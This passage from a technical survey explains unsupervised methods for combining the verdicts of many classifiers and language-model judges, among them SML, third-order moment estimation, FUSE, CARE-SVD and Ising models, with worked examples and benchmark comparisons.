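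Parisi and colleagues tested SML on the simulated panels of 100 classifiers mentioned earlier, with half of the 600 items good. They drew the balanced accuracies uniformly between 0.3 and 0.8, so about 40% of the classifiers were worse than chance. Over 3,000 runs, SML was much more accurate than the majority vote. For panels like these, a normal approximation gives an accuracy of about 85% for the majority vote and above 99.9% for SML with the true weights. Much of the advantage comes from giving negative weights to the classifiers that are worse than chance, so that their votes count as evidence for the opposite answer.

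Starting EM from SML's verdicts improved them only slightly. In a second simulation, 33 of the 100 classifiers formed a cartel that followed a target unrelated to the truth. EM started from the majority vote sometimes stopped at a poor solution, but the cartel harmed SML and EM started from SML far less.

The real-data tests covered 17 classification problems, from diagnosing breast cancer to predicting share prices, with 33 machine-learning methods as judges. The methods trained on separate sets of examples for nine of the problems and on overlapping sets for the other eight. On every problem, EM started from SML had a median balanced accuracy at least as high as EM started from the majority vote. The difference was largest where many methods were close to random. On two stock-exchange datasets and one of place names, starting from the majority vote sometimes gave poor results that starting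 from SML avoided.

The eigenvector was also fairly good at identifying the best classifier. On 13 of the problems, the classifier with the largest entry typically ranked among the true top three of the 33. Its worst typical rank was eighth, on telling male abalone from female.

A dominant eigenvalue is poor evidence that judges err independently, because shared errors can produce one too. In these tests, many classifiers made identical errors on a dataset of songs, which clearly violated independence. Yet the leading eigenvalue accounted for 78% of the total, more than the 70% in a census dataset where Parisi and colleagues considered the assumptions approximately satisfied.

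### Recovering sensitivity and specificity

Two judges with the same balanced accuracy can be very different to work with. One may pass nearly everything and the other nearly nothing. To tell them apart, we also need each judge's mean verdict *μ* and the class imbalance *b*. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, show that

*ψ* = ½(1 + *μ* + *v*√((1 − *b*)/(1 + *b*))),

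*η* = ½(1 − *μ* + *v*√((1 + *b*)/(1 − *b*))).

Here *v* is the judge's value from the covariances, which is 0.64, 0.48 or 0.32 in the example, depending on the judge. Judge 2 passes 83% of the items, so *μ* = 0.83 − 0.17 = 0.66. With *b* = 0.6, the square roots are 0.5 and 2, and the formulas give the correct values, 0.95 and 0.65.

Sometimes *b* is known. Jaffe and colleagues give the example of a disease whose frequency in the population is known from epidemiology. Otherwise, means and covariances leave it open. In the example they fit any share of good items between 67% and 84%, with different judges in each case:

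| | If 70% are good: sensitivity, specificity | If 80% are good: sensitivity, specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 0.95, 0.75 | 0.90, 0.90 |
| Judge 2 | 0.99, 0.54 | 0.95, 0.65 |
| Judge 3 | 0.62, 0.72 | 0.60, 0.80 |

Third-order covariances settle the matter. The third-order covariance of three judges is the average product of their three deviations from their means. If the errors of all three are independent, it equals

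*T* = −2*b*(1 − *b*²)(2*π*₁ − 1)(2*π*₂ − 1)(2*π*₃ − 1).

The factor −2*b*(1 − *b*²) is the average of (*y* − *b*)³, which measures how skewed the true labels are. With 80% good items, a good item lies 0.4 above the mean and a bad one 1.6 below it. Cubing gives the larger distance more weight, so the average is negative, −0.768. With equal numbers of good and bad items, it would be zero.

In the example *T* is −0.147. Dividing by the product 0.64 × 0.48 × 0.32 gives a ratio *α* of −1.5, and

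*b* = −*α*/√(4 + *α*²) = 1.5/2.5 = 0.6.

If 70% of the items were good, as in the table's other explanation, *T* would have been only −0.086. For a larger panel, Jaffe and colleagues fit one *α* to all the triples by least squares. They prove that the errors of all these estimates shrink in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of items.

The estimates can still be rough. In the example, *T* has a standard error of about 0.03 with 1,000 items. An error of that size moves the estimated share of good items to 76% or 83%, and judge 1's specificity to 0.83 or 0.98. The judge's sensitivity moves by only about 0.02, because there are four times as many good items to estimate it from as there are bad items to estimate specificity from.

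Jaffe and colleagues describe a second way to find *b*. They try every value, compute the sensitivities and specificities it implies, and keep the value that makes the observed verdicts most probable. This method was more accurate in their simulations, but it assumes that the errors of all the judges are jointly independent, not just those of any three.

Once they have the sensitivities and specificities, they can use the exact maximum-likelihood vote instead of SML's approximation. They tested it on 19,000 telescope recordings, separating gamma rays from background noise. They trained ten classifiers on 200 random recordings each and repeated the experiment 30 times. The exact vote beat SML every time, by about 2% on average, and both did much better than the majority vote.

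With more than two categories, the method only partly describes a judge's errors. Treating each category in turn as "good" and all others as "bad" gives the probability that a judge recognises each category correctly. But Jaffe and colleagues prove that means and pairwise covariances from these splits can't determine which wrong category a judge chooses. Suppose three categories are equally common, and a judge starts to mistake A for B, B for C and C for A slightly more often, and makes the reverse mistakes less often by the same amount. Every two-way split stays the same. Methods that apply third-order moments to all the categories at once, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues do, avoid this limit.

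### Language models as judges of sampled answers

People often use language-model judges to pick the best of many answers. A model answers the same question 100 times, a panel of judges scores the answers, and the user gets the one with the highest combined score. Here the items are the answers, and an item is good if it is correct.

Lee, Ma and colleagues (*FUSE*, 2026) tried Jaffe and colleagues' method on this task. They used five benchmarks of science, mathematics and general knowledge, answers from a small and a large Llama model, and up to 33 judges. In 7 of the 10 settings, the method chose correct answers less often than a plain average of the judges' scores. Dawid and Skene's method, fitted by EM, did worse than the plain average in all 10.

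The likely reason is that the judges' errors aren't independent. Lee and colleagues checked this by looking at correct and wrong answers separately. On one benchmark, many of the judges' scores were strongly correlated within each group, some positively and others negatively. Under conditional independence, these correlations would all be close to zero.

In the earlier experiments, Jaffe and colleagues trained each classifier on its own random sample, which gave the classifiers different sampling errors. But language models learn from much of the same text, and several judges in this panel were variants of the same reward model. When such judges agree, the maximum-likelihood vote still counts each verdict as independent evidence. If ten judges with sensitivity and specificity of 0.8 all pass an answer, the vote multiplies the odds that it is correct by about a million, when the correct factor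 would be 4 if all ten were copies of one judge.

We can't tell from the failure on this task how much of the loss comes from dependence between judges, because sampling error alone could cause a considerable loss if the method has to estimate 33 judges from the 100 answers to one question. But the measured correlations are direct evidence of dependence, and they fit Li and colleagues' finding that 32 language models carried about as much information as two independent votes.

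### FUSE: reducing the dependence

Lee and colleagues kept the third-order method but changed what goes into it and what comes after. Their method, FUSE, starts with a way to detect dependence without labels. Divide the third-order covariance of judges *i*, *j* and *k* by the ordinary covariance of *i* and *j*. If the errors of any three judges are independent, nearly everything cancels:

*Tᵢⱼₖ* / covarianceᵢⱼ = −2*b*(2*πₖ* − 1).

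This ratio depends only on judge *k*, so it should be the same whichever pair we divide by. FUSE computes the ratio's variance across pairs for each judge and adds up the variances. If the total is clearly above zero, the judges' errors are dependent.

For judge 3 in the example, the ratio should be −1.2 × 0.4 = −0.48 whichever pair of other judges is used. Suppose judges 1 and 2 share errors, equally on good and bad items, that raise their covariance by half. The third-order covariance doesn't change, so the ratio for this pair becomes −0.32. Other pairs in a larger panel still give −0.48, so the shared errors can be detected from the variance of the ratio across pairs.

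A total of zero doesn't prove independence, though. If exactly half the answers are correct, every ratio should be zero, and shared errors like these don't change that. A total of zero also can't show that the shared factor is correctness, and neither can a pass on the tetrad test.

The second step turns each judge's scores into passes and fails. FUSE chooses a separate threshold for each judge, adjusting them one at a time to minimize the total variance. This can remove real dependence between judges. For example, if two judges both favor a certain style, but only when separating good answers from very good ones, a threshold below both groups keeps that shared preference from affecting their verdicts.

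FUSE then applies Jaffe and colleagues' formulas to the thresholded verdicts to estimate *b* and each judge's sensitivity and specificity. It drops judges whose estimated balanced accuracy is below 0.5.

Next, FUSE estimates the probability that each answer is correct, using three judges at a time. It applies the expectation step shown earlier to each triple and averages the results over all triples (5,456 for 33 judges). This avoids assuming that the errors of the whole panel are independent, and it limits the overconfidence. Suppose half the answers are correct, and ten judges with sensitivity and specificity of 0.8 all pass an answer. Each triple then gives a probability of 98.5%. If the ten judges are copies of one judge, the right probability is 80%, so 98.5% is still too high, but it is much better than the near-certainty that comes from treating all ten as independent.

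Finally, FUSE uses logistic regression to fit a weighted combination of the judges' original scores to these probabilities. It chooses the weights that make the pass/fail predictions agree best with the probabilities, counting confident cases most. It then returns the answer with the highest combined score. Using the original scores recovers distinctions that the thresholds removed.

The main competitor, Weaver, by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, also estimates the judges' accuracies but uses correct labels for 5% of the questions. On a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, that means 2,500 labelled answers. The table gives the percentage of questions for which each method chose a correct answer:

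| | Random answer | Dawid–Skene | Plain average | FUSE | Weaver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Large model** | | | | | |
| GPQA | 42.9 | 54.3 | 60.1 | 66.8 | 66.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.3 | 52.4 | 57.6 | 64.4 | 64.1 |
| MATH500 | 78.0 | 81.2 | 92.4 | 92.8 | 93.4 |
| MMLU | 82.6 | 84.8 | 92.4 | 94.1 | 94.9 |
| MMLU Pro | 69.9 | 75.0 | 87.0 | 91.4 | 90.2 |
| **Small model** | | | | | |
| GPQA | 28.3 | 31.7 | 37.8 | 40.5 | 47.1 |
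| GPQA Diamond | 28.3 | 33.0 | 38.4 | 42.7 | 46.5 |
| MATH500 | 49.9 | 55.1 | 75.2 | 83.9 | 74.8 |
| MMLU | 64.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 | 84.9 | 85.7 |
| MMLU Pro | 46.6 | 53.9 | 67.2 | 69.8 | 67.2 |

FUSE beats the plain average in every row, by about four points on average. Against Weaver it wins five rows and loses five, and their averages are almost equal. So on these benchmarks, FUSE matched Weaver without using the labels that Weaver relies on. But FUSE changes the thresholds, the probabilities and the final vote all at once, so its lead over the older method doesn't show which change matters most.

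Labels can also mislead if they come from unrepresentative questions. Lee and colleagues mixed 100 questions from each of five benchmarks and gave Weaver labels from all five. With answers from the small model, FUSE beat Weaver by 4.3 points. The lead grew to 6.8 points when all the labels came from GPQA. The plain average also beat Weaver in both cases.

The gains are small on harder questions. Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered 649 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and seven judges evaluated the answers. A random answer was correct 52.1% of the time. The plain average chose a correct answer for 51.4% of the questions, Weaver for 51.2% and FUSE for 54.3%, or about 14 more questions than random choice.

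FUSE outperformed the plain average except on a set of 123 problems adapted from the shortlist of the International Mathematical Olympiad. On that set, both methods chose correctly for 63.8% of problems, compared with 62.1% for Weaver. The nine judges were almost equally good, so unequal weights could help little. Their errors were also nearly independent, which shows that language-model judges can be independent. But most were only slightly better than chance, and verdicts that are mostly noise may look independent for that reason alone.

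## Errors that judges share: models with more than one factor

Most of the methods so far assume that judges err independently, and they give too much weight to judges who make the same mistakes. The alternative is to include the shared mistakes in the model. One way to do this is to add a confounder, a factor other than quality that moves several judges' scores. Judge *i*'s standardised score on an item then becomes

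*xᵢ* = *λᵢQ* + *γᵢC* + *eᵢ*,

where *C* is the confounder, such as the length of an answer, and *γᵢ* is the judge's loading on it. If quality and the confounder are uncorrelated, the correlation between two judges is *λᵢλⱼ* + *γᵢγⱼ*.

### Three kinds of shared error

Some confounders affect every judge, like the shared preference for long answers that the tetrad test couldn't detect. If each judge's loading on length is half its loading on quality, the correlation between judges *i* and *j* is 1.25 × *λᵢλⱼ*. The factor we recover then mixes quality and length, and its correlation with quality is only 0.89, no matter how many items we score.

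Other confounders affect only a cluster of judges, such as several models from one developer. Such a confounder raises correlations only within the cluster, so the cluster can show up as a block of high values in the correlation matrix.

Two judges can also share an error that the others don't make. In the earlier four-judge example, the two versions of one language model shared such an error, which changed only one of the six correlations.

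These kinds overlap, because three judges with links between every pair can look exactly like a cluster with its own confounder. A method has to model them as one or the other, and the choice can change the weights.

### A cartel with its own target

The cartel that Parisi and colleagues simulated is an extreme kind of cluster among yes-or-no judges. Its members try to match a target of their own instead of the truth, like referees who have agreed to pass any paper from their own school of thought. Member *j* matches the target with balanced accuracy *ξⱼ*, and the target matches the truth with balanced accuracy *πₜ*. The other judges are honest and err independently. With *b* as the class imbalance, the covariances are

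- two honest judges: (2*πᵢ* − 1)(2*πⱼ* − 1)(1 − *b*²)
- an honest judge and a cartel member: (2*πᵢ* − 1)(2*πₜ* − 1)(2*ξⱼ* − 1)(1 − *b*²)
- two cartel members: (2*ξᵢ* − 1)(2*ξⱼ* − 1)(1 − *b*²).

(The last line assumes that the target has the same imbalance as the truth. If it doesn't, the target's own imbalance belongs there.)

The verdicts now depend on two hidden variables, the truth and the target, so the off-diagonal covariances match those of a rank-two matrix, as Parisi and colleagues prove. They conjecture that *k* independent cartels give rank *k* + 1, as we would expect from one factor for the truth and one for each target.

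In the simplest case, the target is unrelated to the truth, so the covariances between honest judges and cartel members are zero. Each group then has its own eigenvector, with zeros for everyone in the other group. The eigenvalue of the honest group is (1 − *b*²) times the sum of its (2*πᵢ* − 1)², and the cartel's is the same sum with *ξ* in place of *π*. SML uses the leading eigenvector, so with enough items it gives weight only to the group with the larger eigenvalue.

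In Parisi and colleagues' simulations, the honest classifiers had balanced accuracies between 0.3 and 0.8, and each one adds 0.093 to its group's eigenvalue on average. The cartel members matched their target with a balanced accuracy of 0.7, so each adds 0.16. The leading eigenvector should therefore switch from the honest group to the cartel once the cartel makes up about 37% of the panel.

The simulations fit this. With a cartel of 20%, SML was still nearly perfect, while the majority vote and EM started from the majority vote were far from perfect. All the methods became less accurate as the cartel grew, and all failed once it was large enough.

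If the cartel's target is slightly related to the truth, the leading eigenvector switches less sharply between the two groups and gives weight to both. The proportions come from a two-by-two matrix with the groups' eigenvalues on its diagonal. Its off-diagonal entry is 2*πₜ* − 1 times the square root of their product, where *πₜ* is the target's balanced accuracy. This matrix is safer to use than the printed formula for the angle *α*, which omits a factor of 2√(1 − *k*₁²), where *k*₁ = 2*πₜ* − 1. With 33 cartel members among 100 classifiers, the eigenvalues are about 5.3 for the cartel and 6.3 for the honest group. If the target has a balanced accuracy of 0.6, the cartel gets about 30% of the squared weights, compared with none when the target is unrelated to the truth.

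Real classifiers can produce a similar pattern without colluding. In the datasets where many classifiers were close to random, the first eigenvalue averaged only 51% of the total, and the second 15%.

### A six-judge panel

In a cartel, each judge follows either the truth or the target. A more common problem is probably a judge that responds to both quality and something else. Suppose six judges each have a loading of 0.5 on quality, and judges 1 to 3 also have a loading of 0.8 on length, which is unrelated to quality. All scores have variance 1.

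The correlation between any two of judges 1 to 3 is 0.5² + 0.8² = 0.89. Every other pair correlates at 0.25. Now repair the diagonal, so that it contains only the variance that comes from the two factors: 0.89 for judges 1 to 3 and 0.25 for judges 4 to 6. The repaired matrix has two nonzero eigenvalues, 2.93 and 0.49. The table shows what happens if we use their eigenvectors as weights:

| Rule | Weight, judges 1–3 | Weight, judges 4–6 | Correlation with quality | Correlation with length |
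|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading eigenvector | 1 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Second eigenvector | −0.34 | 1 | 0.50 | −0.42 |
| Plain average | 1 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Judges 4–6 only | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Best weights | 0.37 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

The plain average tracks quality better than either of the first two eigenvectors. The leading eigenvector produces a score that tracks length more closely than quality, because the three judges that favour long answers share the most variance. The second gives those three judges negative weights, which penalises length but also discards the information about quality in their scores.

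We can calculate the best weights here because we know the loadings. These weights reduce the influence of judges 1 to 3 without removing it. The leading eigenvector would still misweight the judges in this panel if the confounder were weaker, because any positive loading on length shifts its weights towards judges 1 to 3, when they should shift away.

### The rotation problem

Perhaps we could recover the true loadings from the two eigenvectors and then calculate the best weights. Unfortunately, the covariances don't contain enough information. All three sets of loadings below produce the same correlations, apart from rounding:

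| | Judges 1–3, factor A | Judges 1–3, factor B | Judges 4–6, factor A | Judges 4–6, factor B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True loadings (A is quality, B is length) | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 |
| From the eigenvectors | 0.93 | −0.13 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Another solution | 0.94 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

For example, the correlation between judges 1 and 4 is 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0 = 0.25 in the first row, and 0.93 × 0.32 − 0.13 × 0.38 = 0.25 in the second.

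With two factors, each judge can be drawn as an arrow whose coordinates are its loadings. The covariance between two judges depends only on the lengths of their arrows and the angle between them, so rotating all the arrows together changes the loadings but not the covariances. The covariances therefore determine the space that the factors span, but not which direction in it corresponds to quality. With one factor, they determine the loadings up to a sign.

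Eigenvectors give one of the infinitely many rotations. It is the correct one if the true loadings on different factors are orthogonal (the products *λᵢγᵢ* sum to zero over the judges) and the factors differ in strength, measured by the sum of squared loadings.

In the six-judge panel the products add up to 1.2, so the eigenvectors are wrong. The sum would be zero if length raised the scores of judges 1 to 3 and lowered those of judges 4 to 6, with loadings of 0.4 and −0.4. The strengths would then be 1.5 for quality and 0.96 for length, and the leading eigenvector would correctly give all six judges equal weights. If the length loadings were 0.5 and −0.5 instead, both strengths would be 1.5. The panel would split into two uncorrelated groups of three, and every rotation of the two factors would fit the covariances equally well.

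When scores aren't normally distributed, their third-order averages offer another way to separate the factors, because rotation generally changes these averages. This doesn't help with normally distributed scores, for which the third-order averages of deviations from the mean are all zero. Zhao and colleagues use third-order averages in CARE-Tensor, one of two versions of their method CARE. It assumes that quality and the confounder each have two levels, which gives four classes of items. It divides the judges into three groups whose errors are independent of one another, averages the products of three scores, one from each group, and finds the four sets of mean scores that explain these averages.

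### CARE-SVD: separating links from factors

The other version, CARE-SVD, is for numerical scores and uses only covariances. It starts by inverting the covariance matrix. The inverse is called the precision matrix, and it describes how two judges are related once we know the scores of all the others. If an entry is zero, the two judges have nothing further in common. For the four-judge panel with loadings 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, the precision matrix is

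| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Judge 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 2.35 | −1.37 | −0.58 | −0.20 |
| Judge 2 | −1.37 | 2.14 | −0.27 | −0.10 |
| Judge 3 | −0.58 | −0.27 | 1.45 | −0.04 |
| Judge 4 | −0.20 | −0.10 | −0.04 | 1.08 |

A negative entry means that the two judges still agree after we allow for the others. No entry is zero, even though the judges' errors are independent, because the other judges' scores don't determine an item's quality exactly. The remaining variation in quality affects both judges' scores.

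CARE-SVD therefore splits the precision matrix into a difference, *S* − *L*. The matrix *S* is sparse, and its off-diagonal entries are nonzero only for pairs of judges with a direct link. The matrix *L* contains the effect of the hidden factors, and its rank is at most the number of factors.

With one factor and independent errors, the Sherman–Morrison formula gives both parts. This is a formula for inverting a matrix after adding a rank-one matrix to it. Here the covariance matrix is *U* + *λλ*ᵀ, where *U* has the unique variances *uᵢ* on its diagonal and *λλ*ᵀ is the table of products *λᵢλⱼ*. The formula gives

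(*U* + *λλ*ᵀ)⁻¹ = *U*⁻¹ − *ww*ᵀ/(1 + Σ*λᵢ*²/*uᵢ*), where *wᵢ* = *λᵢ*/*uᵢ*.

So *S* is *U*⁻¹, and *L* is the matrix of products *wᵢwⱼ* divided by a constant. The only eigenvector of *L* with a nonzero eigenvalue is *w*. Since *uᵢ* = 1 − *λᵢ*², the entries of *w* are *λᵢ*/(1 − *λᵢ*²), which are the best weights for a one-factor panel. In the example they are 4.74, 2.22, 0.94 and 0.33, and the constant is 7.70. The entry of *L* for judges 1 and 2 is 4.74 × 2.22/7.70 = 1.37, as in the table. An eigenvector of the repaired covariance matrix would give only the loadings, so using the precision matrix saves the step of converting them to weights.

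The split also handles a direct link correctly. Suppose again that judges 3 and 4 share mistakes that raise their correlation from 0.18 to 0.48. The correct *S* then has an entry of −0.61 for this pair, and the eigenvector of *L* becomes (4.74, 2.22, 0.93, 0.02), which again gives the best weights. Judge 4 loses almost all its weight because its scores add so little to judge 3's.

Of course, nobody gives us *S* and *L* separately. CARE-SVD estimates them from the precision matrix *Θ* of the observed scores by minimising

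½ Σ (*Θᵢⱼ* − *Sᵢⱼ* + *Lᵢⱼ*)² + *p* × (sum of the absolute entries of *S*) + *q* × (sum of the absolute eigenvalues of *L*).

The penalty on *S* pushes small entries to zero, leaving only strong links, and the penalty on *L* pushes small eigenvalues to zero, which keeps the number of factors low. Zhao and colleagues chose the weight of the penalties based on performance on a validation set of 15% of the items. That requires human scores, so CARE-SVD as they tested it isn't fully unsupervised.

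The last step is to find the eigenvectors of *L*, decide which one represents quality (the leading one, by default), and use its entries to weight the judges.

The penalties can greatly change the result. In the six-judge panel, length affects three judges, and the split could represent it as three links in *S*. *L* would then have rank one, and its eigenvector would give the best weights, producing a score that correlates with quality at 0.76. If the split puts length into *L* instead, *L* has two eigenvectors and the rotation problem returns.

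### What the theory of CARE-SVD guarantees

Zhao and colleagues prove that the eigenvectors of *L* recover each factor's connections to the judges, except for sign and order. They assume that different factors' connections are orthogonal and differ in strength, and that the factors are unrelated given all the judges' scores.

This last condition is much stronger than it sounds, because two unrelated factors normally become related once we know the scores of judges who respond to both, as happens in the six-judge panel. Suppose that quality and length are unrelated, and that the judges give an answer high marks. Either quality or length could explain the marks, so learning that the answer is long makes it less likely to be good. The conditions do hold if each judge responds to only one factor, a special case that Zhao and colleagues mention, but then a judge who favours long answers couldn't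 respond to quality at all.

The eigenvectors are approximately correct when the conditions nearly hold. Zhao and colleagues show that the error in the eigenvectors grows in proportion to the departure from orthogonality divided by the eigengap of *L*.

Sampling error adds to this. For *n* items, with probability at least 1 − 2e^−*t*, the error in each eigenvector is at most of order √(*t*/*n*)/*δ*, where *δ* is the eigengap. The bound also contains a constant that depends on how the factors' effects are spread over the judges. The proof combines the Davis–Kahan theorem with Chandrasekaran, Parrilo and Willsky's earlier conditions for separating a sparse matrix from a low-rank one.

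A further theorem concerns models that ignore confounders and fit a single factor. Write *L* as a quality part with eigenvalue *a* and a confounding part with largest eigenvalue *c*. If *c* is at most half of *a*, the distance between the leading eigenvector of *L* and the true quality direction, both scaled to length 1, is at most

2*c*/*a*.

When *c* is a tenth of *a*, the bound is 0.2, which corresponds to an angle of about 11 degrees. When *c* is half of *a*, the bound corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. The bound does not apply to the six-judge panel because the length factor there is too strong.

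Zhao and colleagues present this bias as a result of leaving confounders out of the model. But CARE-SVD also uses the leading eigenvector of *L* by default, so it has the same bias if the confounders remain in *L*. Allowing more factors lets the model represent the confounders, but it doesn't align the leading eigenvector with quality.

One proposed adjustment for factors that aren't orthogonal is to multiply the chosen eigenvector by its eigenvalue, then subtract each of the other eigenvectors multiplied by its own eigenvalue. In the original simulations, this improved the estimates when the factors overlapped and made them slightly worse when they didn't. But an eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, so the result depends on which sign the software returns. If we apply the rule to the covariance eigenvectors of the six-judge panel, the correlation with quality changes from 0.62 to either 0.58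 or 0.67, depending on the signs.

### Ising models for yes-or-no judges

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, describe the dependence between pass/fail judges directly, without naming a confounder. They borrow the Ising model from physics, where it describes how neighbouring magnets align. Let *Jᵢ* be 1 if judge *i* passes an item and 0 if it fails it. For items of a given class, good or bad, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

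exp(Σ *hᵢJᵢ* + Σ *WᵢⱼJᵢJⱼ*),

where the second sum counts each pair once. The field *hᵢ* describes judge *i*'s own tendency to pass items of that class. The coupling *Wᵢⱼ* describes the dependence between two judges: with all other votes fixed, a pass from judge *j* multiplies the odds that judge *i* also passes by e^*Wᵢⱼ*. If all the couplings are zero, we are back to conditional independence.

If the couplings are the same for good and bad items, they cancel when we compare the two classes, and the best rule is still a weighted vote, but with different weights than under independence. Suppose two judges are each right on 80% of good items and 80% of bad ones. On good items, both pass 75% of the time, both fail 15% of the time, and they disagree 10% of the time. On bad items, both fail 75% of the time, both pass 15% of the time, and they again disagree 10% of the time. Two passes then multiply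 the odds that an item is good by 0.75/0.15 = 5, compared with 16 if the judges were independent.

If the couplings differ between classes, whether judges agree is itself evidence of an item's class, so the best rule also has terms for pairs of votes. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that ignoring this evidence can cause errors that remain however many judges are added. In their theorem, the judges vote almost as a bloc on good items, usually passing them but sometimes failing them, and do not vote as a bloc on bad items. Each judge is better than chance, yet a rule that assumes independence always rejects the good items that the bloc fails. The best rule accepts them because near-unanimous rejection by this panel is a sign of quality, though such a panel seems contrived.

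They also give an example with three judges whose accuracies are known. For one pattern of votes, assuming independence gives a 97% chance that the item is good, while the true chance is 4%. This pattern occurs on only 0.25% of items, so the error has little effect on overall accuracy. The probabilities they list imply that the rule that assumes independence is right on 84% of all items and the best rule on 86%.

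The gains on real data are larger. Ten language models judged whether passages answered a question, whether comments were toxic and whether news summaries were correct. Balasubramanian and colleagues fitted each weighted model by a form of EM, without labels, and then measured the percentage of items classified correctly:

| | Majority vote | Weighted vote assuming independence | Ising, same couplings | Ising, separate couplings |
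|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80.4 | 82.0 | 89.9 | 91.2 |
| Toxicity | 69.5 | 69.4 | 78.0 | 79.2 |
| Summaries | 56.1 | 73.7 | 80.6 | 80.1 |

Most of the improvement comes from allowing any dependence between judges. The Ising model with the same couplings for both classes also produces a weighted vote, but it is 7 to 9 points more accurate than the weighted vote that assumes independence. Using separate couplings for each class adds about one point on two tasks but loses half a point on summaries, even though the estimated couplings differ most between classes on that task. They are almost four times as strong overall for correct summaries as for incorrect ones.

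The couplings also show which judges depend on each other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had the strongest coupling on every task, from 0.42 on summaries to 0.69 on toxicity. A coupling of 0.69 means that a pass from one judge doubles the odds of a pass from the other. Models from the same developer were usually more strongly coupled than models from different developers, although the two DeepSeek models were an exception on summaries.

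On relevance, the average coupling was only slightly lower between models from different developers (0.38) than between Anthropic's models (0.40). This looks more like one factor affecting all ten judges than like separate clusters. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that a weak hidden factor produces couplings close to the products of the judges' loadings on it, so similar loadings would give nearly equal couplings. Such a factor could be a shared bias or differences in how hard the passages are to judge.

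## Which factor is quality? The leading factor against the others

CARE-SVD can find several factors, but each item needs a single score, so the method needs a rule for deciding which factor is quality. By default, it chooses the leading factor. One premise behind this rule is that quality is the strongest influence the judges share, because confounders are usually weaker or affect only some of the judges. The other is that the strongest shared influence appears as the leading eigenvector of *L*, the part of the precision matrix that holds the hidden factors.

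Either premise can be false. The first depends on the judges and items, and we can test it only with scores from outside the panel. The second is mathematical and can be false when the factors' effects on the judges aren't orthogonal.

### A test on scoring tasks

Zhao and colleagues tested the rule by treating each factor in turn as quality and measuring the MAE of the resulting scores. They could compare factors on only four of their six datasets, because *L* had no usable second factor on FeedbackQA (answers to questions) or on a set of summaries. Of these four, ASSET contains simplified sentences rated from 0 to 100, and Review-5K contains papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. UltraFeedback contains chatbot answers, with reference scores that come partly from GPT-4. For Yelp, the judges had to infer a reviewer's star rating from the text of the review.

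| | ASSET | Review-5K | UltraFeedback | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading factor | 27.1 | 1.95 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Second factor | 31.8 | 2.22 | 0.78 | 1.07 |
| Third factor | 32.4 | 3.12 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Fourth factor | 30.5 | 2.67 | 1.00 | 1.13 |
| Fifth factor | 31.8 | 3.37 | 1.04 | 1.10 |
| Plain average | 33.7 | 2.27 | 0.69 | 1.04 |
| Majority vote | 31.2 | 2.61 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

The leading factor has the lowest error on all four datasets, 11% to 27% lower than the best of the other factors. If all five factors were equally good, the leading one would have only a 1 in 625 chance of having the lowest error on all four by chance.

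But some of the losing factors also did surprisingly well. On ASSET, all four beat the plain average, and the fourth factor also beat the majority vote. The second factor beat the average on Review-5K, and the third did so on Yelp. If these factors are confounders, why would they predict the reference scores better than the judges' average?

One possibility is that the other factors contain some quality, since eigenvectors needn't match the true influences. Another is that scores can have a low MAE if they are at about the right level, even if they rank the items badly. If the five star ratings on Yelp are equally common, giving every review three stars has an MAE of 1.2, not much worse than the plain average. If the human ratings on ASSET are spread evenly from 0 to 100, giving every sentence a 50 has an MAE of 25, which is lower than any in the table.

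Zhao and colleagues don't explain how they converted factor scores into marks, and the method could matter a lot. If they rescaled the scores to match the mean and spread of some labelled items, even a poor factor would gain an advantage over the plain average, which had no such correction. If they used the eigenvector's entries as weights in an average of the marks, the leading factor would gain an advantage over the other factors. When all the leading eigenvector's entries are positive, every other eigenvector must have some negative entries to be orthogonal to it, and a weighted average with negative weights can fall far outside the rating scale.

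Tuning may have helped the leading factor too. Zhao and colleagues used their labelled validation set to choose CARE-SVD's penalty weight from 11 values between 0.1 and 10. If they picked the value that gave the leading factor the lowest error, the tuning favoured that factor over the others.

The validation set is also large. It holds 15% of the items, so UltraFeedback, Yelp and the summaries, with 5,000 items each, had 750 labels each for tuning. By Dawes's estimate of 15 to 20 observations per predictor, 300 to 400 labels would be enough to fit weights for 20 judges directly. Zhao and colleagues didn't compare CARE-SVD with weights fitted this way.

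### Gains over other methods

CARE-SVD also had the lowest MAE of the five methods in the main comparison. Two of the other methods estimate each judge's accuracy but assume that quality is the only hidden factor. One treats scores as discrete labels and the other as continuous.

| | ASSET | FeedbackQA | Review-5K | Summaries | UltraFeedback | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 31.15 | 0.82 | 2.61 | 1.42 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
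| Plain average | 33.66 | 0.83 | 2.27 | 1.39 | 0.69 | 1.04 |
| One factor, discrete | 29.07 | 0.79 | 2.59 | 1.36 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| One factor, continuous | 33.93 | 0.88 | 2.60 | 1.36 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| CARE-SVD | 27.63 | 0.73 | 1.96 | 1.33 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

The headline figure is a 26.8% reduction in error on UltraFeedback relative to the majority vote. The plain average is much better than the majority vote on that dataset, and CARE-SVD's error is only 9% lower than the average's. Across the datasets, CARE-SVD's gain over the average ranges from 5% on the summaries to 33% on Yelp.

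Zhao and colleagues also report overall gains of 17.4% over the average and 12.8% over the majority vote. These figures match those we get by summing the MAEs of all six datasets, but ASSET dominates that sum because its scale runs to 100. Taking the mean of the six datasets' percentage gains instead gives 15% over the average and 18% over the majority vote, so the gain over the majority vote becomes the larger one.

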